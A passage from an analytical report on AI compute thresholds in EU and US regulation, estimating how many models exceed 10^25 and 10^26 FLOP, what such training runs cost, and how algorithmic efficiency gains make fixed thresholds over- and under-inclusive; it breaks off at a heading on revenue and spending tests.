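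The price drops reported so far are much smaller than those in the glut scenarios. A 40% drop, the largest reported for long leases, would take H100 rental prices from their late-November level to $1.77 an hour. A 10^25 FLOP training run would then cost about $12 million, roughly what it cost in October 2025.

The price would probably fall to $1 only if large customers cut back just as a lot of new capacity arrived, and both could happen in 2027. IT之家 reports that SpaceX expects to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and plans to add about 10 more. According to NOWnews, Anthropic and Google can cancel their SpaceX contracts with 90 days' notice once their initial commitments end.

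## Who can cross the thresholds now?

Public estimates put 36 models from 13 developers above 10^25 FLOP, and three models from two developers above 10^26. The real totals are almost certainly higher, because most of the models that the largest laboratories released in 2026 have no public compute figures.

### The 33 models of mid-2025

Epoch AI has made the most careful count, and by mid-2025 it had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP. Its researchers reviewed every recent release from companies with enough hardware for a very large training run, such as Google, Meta and ByteDance. To find lesser-known developers, they then checked the top-scoring models on benchmarks and the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models. They considered a model a candidate for the count if it scored at least as well as the weakest model known to have passed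 10^25 FLOP.

Twelve companies trained the 33 models. OpenAI trained eight, Google six and Anthropic five, together more than half. xAI, Meta, Z.ai, Mistral and the American start-up Inflection AI trained two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco trained one each. Mistral, based in France, was the only company from the European Union.

Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute with formulas like the two that the European Commission recommends if the developer publishes either the model's size and the amount of training data or the number of chips and the length of the run. It rated nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For many closed models, it used benchmark scores instead. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve to the scores and training compute of models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that would correspond to the closed model's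 score. It used the median across benchmarks as its estimate.

To test this method, Epoch AI applied it to models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

Eight models on the list have no training-compute estimate. Epoch AI included OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 because they probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which it estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It included three video generators because viewers preferred their output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI and Google have more chips.

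The total of 33 models could be too high or too low. Epoch AI named another 22 that it thinks used less than 10^25 FLOP, but it cannot rule out that they used more. Six of the 33 have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so they would not count if those estimates were slightly too high. One of the six is Inflection-2.5. Its developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead estimated 10^25 FLOP because Inflection-2.5 performs better than Inflection-2, which used that much.

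### The count in 2026

The list still had 33 models in November 2026. A separate Epoch AI table of capability scores, which runs to June 2026, includes compute estimates for three later models above the line: xAI's Grok 4 (5 × 10^26), OpenAI's GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10^25). Adding them gives 36 models and makes Alibaba the thirteenth developer. Grok 4 is also above 10^26, along with xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

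Epoch AI labels all three new estimates "speculative", meaning they may be wrong by a factor of up to 30. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's probable range runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. On public evidence, only xAI has clearly trained a model above 10^26.

The same table includes at least 17 flagship models without compute figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, ranging from Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. All probably exceed 10^25. If each came from its own training run, the total by June 2026 would be 53. However, some probably share a pretraining run, and Epoch AI does not separately count releases built on the same run.

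The number of the 17 that exceed 10^26 FLOP is less certain. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. It also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Either laboratories have trained much larger models without disclosing their compute, or the largest runs have grown more slowly.

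Some evidence points to a slowdown in 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the big companies put a lot of compute into experiments to find better training recipes before committing to long pretraining runs. Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model. But this evidence covers only 2025, and a company that has found a good recipe has a reason to scale it up.

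### Two forecasts made in 2025

In spring 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median was 81 models, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148.

The forecast uses a model fitted to 296 notable AI models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database. It projects that the total computing used for AI grows 4.1-fold a year in the median case. That rate is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth in the historical data and a separate forecast of 3.4-fold growth, which has three times the weight. The forecast then assumes that 40% of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

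The last step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 90% of the total, and Kumar and Manning assumed this pattern would hold. They allowed the largest run to use between about 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. That share strongly affects the results, because a smaller one leaves more compute for other runs of similar size.

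Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead from the largest training run each year, projecting its compute from hardware spending, price-performance and training length. It then uses the historical distribution of model sizes to estimate the sizes of that year's other models. In the middle scenario, about 10 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and 235 by the start of 2030. In the conservative scenario, spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, and in the aggressive one it reaches $1 trillion.

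| By the end of | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | about 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | about 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | not stated |
| 2029 | not forecast | not forecast | 235 (61–528) |

(Brackets show 90% intervals for Kumar and Manning, and the conservative and aggressive scenarios for Epoch AI.)

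Epoch AI's figures for later years depend on a huge build-out. The middle scenario requires a $200 billion cluster in 2030 and about 50 gigawatts of power for training alone, half the power Epoch AI expected all AI to use worldwide. Its researchers first assumed a $300 billion cluster but lowered the figure because the power demand looked unreasonable.

Both groups tested their models against past data. Kumar and Manning's intervals contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted their model to data from those years, so this was an easy test. For 2024, which they had left out of the fit, they predicted 23 models above 10^25, compared with Epoch AI's count of 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest run to match GPT-4o. Epoch AI's test was stricter because it used only data up to 2022 to predict 2024. Its predictions were off by an average of five models across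 four thresholds.

### How the forecasts have held up

The forecasts for 10^25 look about right so far. At the end of 2025 the known count was 36, or 42 with the six flagships released that year without a compute figure, against Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 45. The June 2026 count of 53 is just inside their range for the end of the year, with six months of releases still to come. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably cross the EU line in the coming months, which fits a median forecast of 32 new models during 2026.

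The known count above 10^26 is three, which is at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for 2025 and far below both forecasts for 2026. Even if all 17 undisclosed flagships were separate runs above 10^26, the total in June 2026 would have been 20. The forecasts could still be right, since the laboratories have released newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that they are. Epoch AI found that the early count above 10^26 depends mainly on how many developers train models close in size to the largest one. Only xAI is publicly known to have done so.

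Neither forecast is a count of the models that a law covers. Kumar and Manning pointed out that a Chinese model available only in China falls outside both the European and the American rules. They were also unsure whether the EU would treat video generators as general-purpose models, but the Commission's guidelines, published a few months later, include text-to-video models. A company that heavily modifies someone else's model can also become a provider, which adds models that neither forecast includes.

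### Developers above and near each line

The next table lists each developer's largest model with a public training-compute estimate. The model counts include Epoch AI's 33 models and the three later ones.

| Developer | Models above 10^25 | Largest model with an estimate | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 3 | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| Anthropic | 5 | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| OpenAI | 9 | GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
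| Meta | 2 | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Google | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Z.ai | 2 | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | 1 | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | 2 | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Alibaba | 1 | Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | 1 | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | 1 | Metabrain AI | 1.1 × 10^25 |
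| Inflection AI | 2 | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Moonshot | 0 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 |

The order partly reflects what companies disclose. Google's place, for example, is based on a model from 2023, because Epoch AI has no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or its successors. Meta was still training Behemoth when Epoch AI compiled its list.

Chinese companies that publish their models' parameters mostly stay below 10^25 FLOP of training compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, is estimated to be 3% below that threshold, and it scores about the same as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index. The estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten, so the model could be above or below the threshold. If the estimate is right, DeepSeek could have crossed the threshold with another 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At the rate its chips achieved for V3, that would take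 about 250,000 GPU-hours, or $500,000 at $2 an hour.

A developer that has crossed the threshold may later release models that fall below it. Z.ai's GLM-4 used about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but its GLM-4.7, released in December 2025, used 4.4 × 10^24. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b used 4.9 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4. Better training methods let companies build stronger models with fewer operations, and smaller models are also cheaper to run for customers.

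No Chinese model has a public estimate above 10^26 FLOP. A shortage of chips is probably one reason, but it doesn't make such a run impossible. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. If Colossus 2 is equivalent to at least 700,000 H100s, Epoch AI's figure for the previous largest, Horinger is equivalent to at least about 49,000. A training run using 49,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two months, but Huawei would have to use the whole site for it.

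### What a smaller developer's run costs

Inflection AI reported that it trained Inflection-2, announced in late 2023, with 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU threshold. On rented H100s, that run would have cost more than $56 million at the height of the 2023 shortage and about $20 million in early 2024, and would cost about $21 million in late November 2026. For a start-up that rents older chips, the price of reaching the EU threshold has not fallen in almost three years.

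For Mistral Large, Epoch AI instead estimated compute from the known cost of the training run. It divided that cost by the hourly price of Scaleway, a company that rents out GPUs, to get the chip time, and from that estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate depends heavily on the rental price. If Mistral paid 10% more per hour than Epoch AI assumed, the same spending covered only about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is right at the threshold. If it got a 30% discount, the model used almost 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

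Epoch AI used the same kind of evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had suggested that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI concluded that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator who knew only the price could not tell whether such a model was just above the European threshold or almost at the American one.

### Bigger budgets or cheaper compute?

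Most of the growth in training compute comes from bigger budgets. Epoch AI projects that, for the largest run, hardware spending grows about threefold a year, price-performance 1.3-fold, and run length 1.13-fold, which together increase compute about 4.4-fold. Run length counts as part of the budget because a longer run on the same chips costs proportionally more. The factors multiply, so their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale. Bigger budgets account for 82% of the growth and cheaper compute for 18%.

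If price-performance improves 49% a year, as Epoch AI more recently estimated, and total growth is 4.6-fold a year, the share of growth that comes from cheaper compute rises to 26%. Kumar and Manning draw on a forecast that attributes more of the growth to better chips. In that forecast, the world's AI computing power grows 1.35-fold a year through more chips and 1.65-fold through faster ones, and the share that companies use for AI work grows 1.5-fold. Faster chips account for about 40% of the combined growth, but each one costs more, so the saving per operation is smaller than the gain in speed.

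These shares describe the largest run, but cheaper compute has a greater effect on the number of models above a fixed threshold, because many models are only just above it. If each developer had spent the same money on hardware with the price-performance of two years earlier, every run would have been smaller by a factor of 1.7, assuming price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year. Eight of the 25 models with compute estimates on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list would then have been below 10^25. If price-performance improves 49% a year, twelve would have been. Cheaper hardware may therefore explain between a third and half of the 25, although errors in the estimates could easily move several models across the threshold.

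This applies to companies that buy new chips. H100 rents hardly changed between early 2024 and late 2026, so a developer that rents them and crosses the threshold now does so because it has more money. The largest companies have much more than they did in 2023. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure that year and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

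Another cause is growth in the number of developers and models, which happens regardless of what each training run costs. In its middle scenario, Epoch AI assumes the number of notable models released each year rises by 18% a year, in line with the trend since 2010.

### Who could cross 10^25

Many more companies could cross the EU threshold than the 13 known to have done so. A run at the threshold costs about $21 million on rented H100s, and a newcomer could still rent that much compute at short notice, by Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. MiniMax or Z.ai could pay for such a run with 10% to 15% of its yearly spending on research compute.

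The leading laboratories do not control enough chips to keep others out. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has also risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

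The number of developers stays low because few have a reason to train such a model. DeepSeek and Moonshot have built strong models with less compute, and most other companies can adapt an open model for far less than $21 million. The pool of capable teams is also small. Cheah estimated in 2024 that fewer than 50 teams worldwide needed more than 128 H100s for training, and a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days takes 25 times as many chips.

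### Who could cross 10^26

The American threshold still separates the largest companies from the rest. Reaching it on rented H100s costs about $207 million at late-November prices, not counting experiments. That is almost all of Z.ai's annual research compute budget and one and a half times MiniMax's. Companies of that size would also struggle to find 32,500 H100s to rent together for 90 days.

The same $207 million run is a small expense for the leading AI companies. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 works out at more than $100 million a day, so the run would use about two days' worth. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knew of in September, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it would perform 10^26 FLOP in about four days.

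OpenAI, Google and Meta have budgets on a similar scale, so at least one of their 2026 flagship models has probably passed 10^26, although none has a public estimate above that level. Outside the five leading laboratories, the most likely candidates are companies that own large amounts of computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Nvidia, ByteDance and Alibaba have each passed 10^25 and could probably pay for a run ten times as large, though export controls make it harder for the two Chinese companies to get the chips.

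## Can one threshold catch too many models and miss others?

A fixed threshold can be over-inclusive, catching models or developers that lawmakers did not mean to burden, and at the same time under-inclusive, missing ones they wanted to watch. Both errors tend to grow with time, because cheaper compute lets more developers cross the threshold and better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP and stay below it.

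### A worked example

Suppose a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Suppose also that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, roughly the older hardware trend, and that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year.

| Year | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | FLOP for the capability that took 10^26 in year 0 | Cost of that capability |
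|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140M | 10^26 | $140M |
| 1 | $100M | 3.3 × 10^25 | $33M |
| 2 | $71M | 1.1 × 10^25 | $7.9M |
| 3 | $51M | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.9M |

After three years, the same number of FLOP costs 2.7 times less (1.4³) and the same capability needs 27 times fewer FLOP (3³), so the capability costs about 74 times less.

A company with $60 million to spend on a training run could not have crossed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in year 0, but it can in year 3. In year 3, a company with $2 million can train a model that matches the one lawmakers had in mind when they chose that threshold. Its run uses 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the American and European thresholds.

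Whether the law should cover the $60 million company depends on the law's purpose. With year-3 methods, the company's model is as capable as a year-0 model trained on 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, so the law should cover it if the purpose is to regulate every model above a fixed level of danger. The law covers too much if it is meant to spare smaller companies, as California's is, or to single out the most advanced models, as the EU's is. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a leading developer at the threshold in year 0 would use 125 times as much compute by year 3, far more than the $51 million run.

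Heim and Koessler also distinguish cheaper compute from better algorithms. Cheaper compute changes who can build a model at a given number of FLOP, but not how risky that model is. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to take "increased hardware efficiency" into account when it amends the threshold, and they suspect that this wording reflects a misunderstanding. Better algorithms do change the risk at a given number of FLOP, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But lowering it would cover more start-ups and academics, and raising it to spare them would leave more capable models without oversight.

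### How fast do training methods improve?

The threefold rate in the example comes from a 2024 Epoch AI paper led by Anson Ho, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. It used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, lists two similar estimates. One is Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year. The other comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of running a model at a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and about threefold a year for open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

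Newer estimates that include reinforcement learning are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then fitted the equation

C = k × log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute and b the quality of its methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, so that only compute differed. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute raises the score by about 0.39. Among models at the frontier, b rose by about 0.30 a year. A developer would need about six times as much compute to get the same gain without better methods, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year.

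The range around that figure runs from 1 (no progress) to 50, mainly because k is so uncertain. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, gave rates of 5, 4 and 20. Ho and colleagues found a rate of about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40, for the models with the best methods at each date rather than the most capable ones. Their equation also assumes that methods improve as fast at 10^25 FLOP as at 10^21, but they lacked the data to test this.

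The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI development. For each capability level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds the model that had reached that level with the least compute at each date. The rate of "catch-up" is how fast that compute falls over time. Across the levels, the median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

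*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a twofold annual rate at one level and a 30,000-fold rate at another, where the data span only seven months. The three levels with more than two years of data give 9-, 11- and 16-fold, which seem the better guide. In the comments, a critic objected that later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks and to use extra computation when they answer, but still thought that threefold was too low for catch-up. The author expected a rate of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

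Part of the gap between these estimates comes from distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to isolate the effect of a model's own training compute, while MIRI included them. MIRI's choice fits a legal threshold better, because neither the EU nor California counts the parent model's training toward a distilled model's total.

The next table repeats the three-year calculation with each rate, again starting at $140 million and with compute 1.4 times cheaper each year.

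| Annual efficiency gain | Estimate | FLOP after three years | Cost after three years | Time until a 10^26 capability needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Epoch AI, 2024 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.9M | 25 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, frontier models | 4.6 × 10^23 | $240,000 | 15 months |
| 9× | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 1.4 × 10^23 | $70,000 | 13 months |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 2.4 × 10^22 | $12,000 | 10 months |
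| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 4.6 × 10^20 | $240 | 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe because it implies that a single old Nvidia A100 could do the whole run in under three weeks at peak speed. A rate that holds for a few months after a breakthrough, while other developers copy it, need not hold for three years. The times in the last column are shorter than that. Even at the slowest rate, the compute needed for a capability that first took ten times the EU threshold falls below the threshold in about two years. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, it takes 15 months.

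Compute prices matter much less. If operations per dollar grew 49% a year, Epoch AI's newer estimate, 10^26 FLOP would cost $42 million after three years instead of $51 million. If rents stayed flat, as H100 rents roughly did from early 2024 to late 2026, it would still cost $140 million. The under-inclusive error would grow in either case.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, also gives a range of 3 to 60 for efficiency estimates. It concludes that regulators would have to lower a threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models beneath it. Lowering it works only while training still needs large clusters that a government can monitor. The paper argues that governance based on compute would probably become infeasible if training a dangerous model needed only a single consumer chip.

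### Distillation, reinforcement learning and run-time compute

A developer can also stay below a threshold by using existing techniques. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using more compute when the model runs. EU rules already address some of these. They count the compute behind a company's own reused models and apply the one-third rule to changes in other companies' models. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so it rarely comes close to a third.

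Distillation leaves a larger gap, but a new capability can't first appear that way, because someone has to train the parent model. If that training run is above the threshold, the parent's developer has the legal duties. A commenter on MIRI's post argued for this reason that fast catch-up would be less dire for governance if distillation explained it. That is true for early warning, but it is less reassuring about the spread of capabilities, since the copies may come from companies with weaker safeguards and no duty to report.

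Reinforcement learning counts towards the EU and California totals, but a developer using it can still stay below the thresholds because it can add a lot of capability with few operations. For example, DeepSeek used only about 5% more GPU-hours to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1. Starting with a small base model reduces the total further, because each attempt at a task takes fewer operations.

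Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI appears to have focused on reinforcement learning on a smaller model instead of scaling up pretraining again. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier.

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so any comparison relies on estimates. The smallest run that Epoch AI considered for GPT-4.5, 40,000 H100s for 90 days, comes to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is nearly twice Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5. If both estimates are roughly right, GPT-5 stayed below the American threshold that GPT-4.5 crossed, even though GPT-5 is the stronger model.

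Training-compute thresholds don't count the compute a model uses when it runs. A developer can improve a model's results by having it reason at length before it answers, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index when it reasoned at length and 41 when it didn't, with the same parameters and the same training FLOP. *Beyond Training* compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches a duty to run-time compute. The extra compute costs money with every use, which limits how widely a small developer could offer such a model, but a single user with a dangerous request might need very little of it.

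### What the critics dispute

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, disputes that more compute means more risk. She argues that the relationship is highly uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to track, and that no law includes a justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another figure. Researchers have predicted poorly which abilities will appear at which scale, so a legislature cannot know where to put the threshold. When she wrote, no released model met the 10^26 threshold in the US executive order. In her view, the rule addressed hypothetical future models while existing ones were already doing harm.

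Her evidence is that small models often beat much bigger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. She credits better data and optimisation, much of it outside traditional training.

Those comparisons use parameters, but the thresholds count operations. Falcon 180B has 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B but used only about five times as many FLOP in training. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7 × 10^23 FLOP for the 8B model by the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, against an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. All the models in her examples are below 10^25 FLOP, so they show that FLOP is a poor way to rank mid-sized models, but not that the thresholds missed anything dangerous in 2024. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which came out a year later, support her argument better.

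*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators should look at data. A small model with the right data can match or beat a large one on a particular task, and some of those tasks are risky. The paper's main example is a test of picking out objects in images, which can be used in military targeting. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4.

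This is a fair objection to using size as a measure of danger in a narrow field, but UniLSeg is a specialised model and the EU and state laws cover general ones. The paper also reports that the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test fell by 42% in under a year, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion operations, while accuracy rose. Counts that small can only describe processing one image, whereas the thresholds count the computation used to train a model.

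The point about narrow models matters most in biology. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools take about a hundredth of the compute of general models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. They are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for such tools.

Other critics say that compute once worked as a proxy but no longer does. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumes that bigger pretraining runs drive progress, and that recent events have undermined this assumption. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining compute as its example of a proxy that went wrong, because reinforcement learning and run-time compute now matter more. The laws in force avoid part of this criticism because they count the compute used for reinforcement learning.

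### The reply: filter first, then test

Heim and Koessler concede most of Hooker's factual points, including that some low-compute models are dangerous and that thresholds will need updating. But they argue that she misjudges what a threshold is for. They want it to serve only as a first filter, and they think cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. In their view, crossing a compute threshold should therefore bring light duties such as notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and the results should determine whether more burdensome safeguards are required.

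Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what needs closer review. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full risk assessment only after finding that a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" that needs a way to be updated.

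Using the threshold as a first filter addresses over-inclusion well. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer does some tests and the regulator requires nothing more. The filter does much less for under-inclusion, because nobody is required to test a model that never reaches the threshold. A regulator can reduce that problem by setting the threshold low, which causes more false alarms, or by acting on other evidence about models below it.

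The EU's system is closer to Heim and Koessler's scheme than the American ones are, because providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP. California's definition allows neither, but the duties on every frontier developer there are light enough to justify a crude filter by Heim and Koessler's standard.

They also expected compute to become a less reliable proxy gradually, and thought techniques applied after pretraining were unlikely to let a model match others that had used orders of magnitude more compute. That has roughly held so far. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matches GPT-5 with about a seventh of the estimated compute. The gap is large but less than one order of magnitude, and it opened within eight months.

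The biggest spenders may also stay ahead, because efficiency gains help them too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes an "access effect", in which these gains let more developers reach a given performance, and a "performance effect", in which they let each developer reach higher performance. If a leading laboratory uses more efficient methods on far more chips, it will usually reach a dangerous capability first. A high threshold would then still give early warning, even though it would miss the developers that follow.

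### The *Certified Safe* forecast

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier AI models much as the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, put the cost of training a model with "capabilities at the compute threshold" of 10^26 FLOP at over $150 million in 2024. It forecast that the same capabilities would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. The figures come from Paul Scharre's report for CNAS, *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024). On the trends CNAS used, the cost of a given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, compared with about 1,300-fold in the worked example above.

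A fall from $150 million to $1 million in four years is about 3.5-fold a year, so the forecast implies a cost of about $12 million in 2026. The cost seems to have fallen that far before 2026. xAI's Grok 3, one of the few models with a public estimate above 10^26 FLOP, was released in February 2025 and scored between 45 and 50 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index that MIRI used. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 in September 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That much compute on H100s at 40% utilisation would cost about $5 million at $2 per GPU-hour, or $8 million at late-November 2026 rents.

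This comparison is too favourable to the forecast in some ways. One critic of MIRI's method said xAI was widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient training, which makes Grok 3 easy to catch. DeepSeek's score may also partly reflect tuning for benchmarks and run-time compute. However, a 10^26 run with 2024 methods would probably have been weaker than Grok 3, so the forecast set a lower bar than matching Grok 3.

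Training a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would now cost $1 million by 2028 even if progress were little faster than the slowest estimate. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, matching it in September 2027 would take about 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $900,000 at late-November rents. MIRI's critic expected faster progress, predicting that by September 2026 some model would score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The index has been revised since, so current scores can't confirm whether one did. All these figures cover only the final training run.

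A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss a developer that reaches the 2024 capability for the $100,000 forecast in *Certified Safe*, because that developer would use far fewer FLOP. The paper argued from this forecast that, with a single AI chip costing about $30,000, a regulator would have to raise the threshold or end up regulating anyone with a few chips. That conclusion is doubtful because the cost of crossing 10^26 FLOP falls only with the price of compute. If that price falls 1.4-fold a year, the cost drops from $150 million in 2024 to about $39 million in 2028 and $20 million in 2030, still far more than a developer with a few chips could afford. On rented H100s, the cost had instead risen to about $207 million in late November 2026.

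### Which error shows in 2026?

The evidence suggests that the American threshold catches too few models. Crossing 10^26 costs about $200 million, and the only developers with public estimates above it are xAI and Anthropic, so there is no sign that it burdens small companies. GPT-5 falls below the threshold, if the estimate holds, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a tenth of it. Missing GPT-5 has limited consequences because OpenAI would still be a frontier developer under California's law if GPT-4.5 or any later model crossed the threshold, though it would not have to produce a transparency report for GPT-5. A company such as DeepSeek, whose known models are all below 10^26, would have no duties under that law.

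The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP catches too many models and also misses others. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so it is presumed to match the most advanced models, though it no longer comes near them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs like GPT-5, but the presumption doesn't cover it because its estimated training compute is 3% below the threshold. Over-inclusion is better documented, since 36 known models are above the threshold, and cheaper hardware may account for between a third and half of those with estimates on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. The evidence for under-inclusion depends on less certain numbers, such as the rough estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is a safer example, because its actual training compute would have to be 2.6 times the estimate to reach the threshold.

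## Do revenue and spending tests solve the problem?

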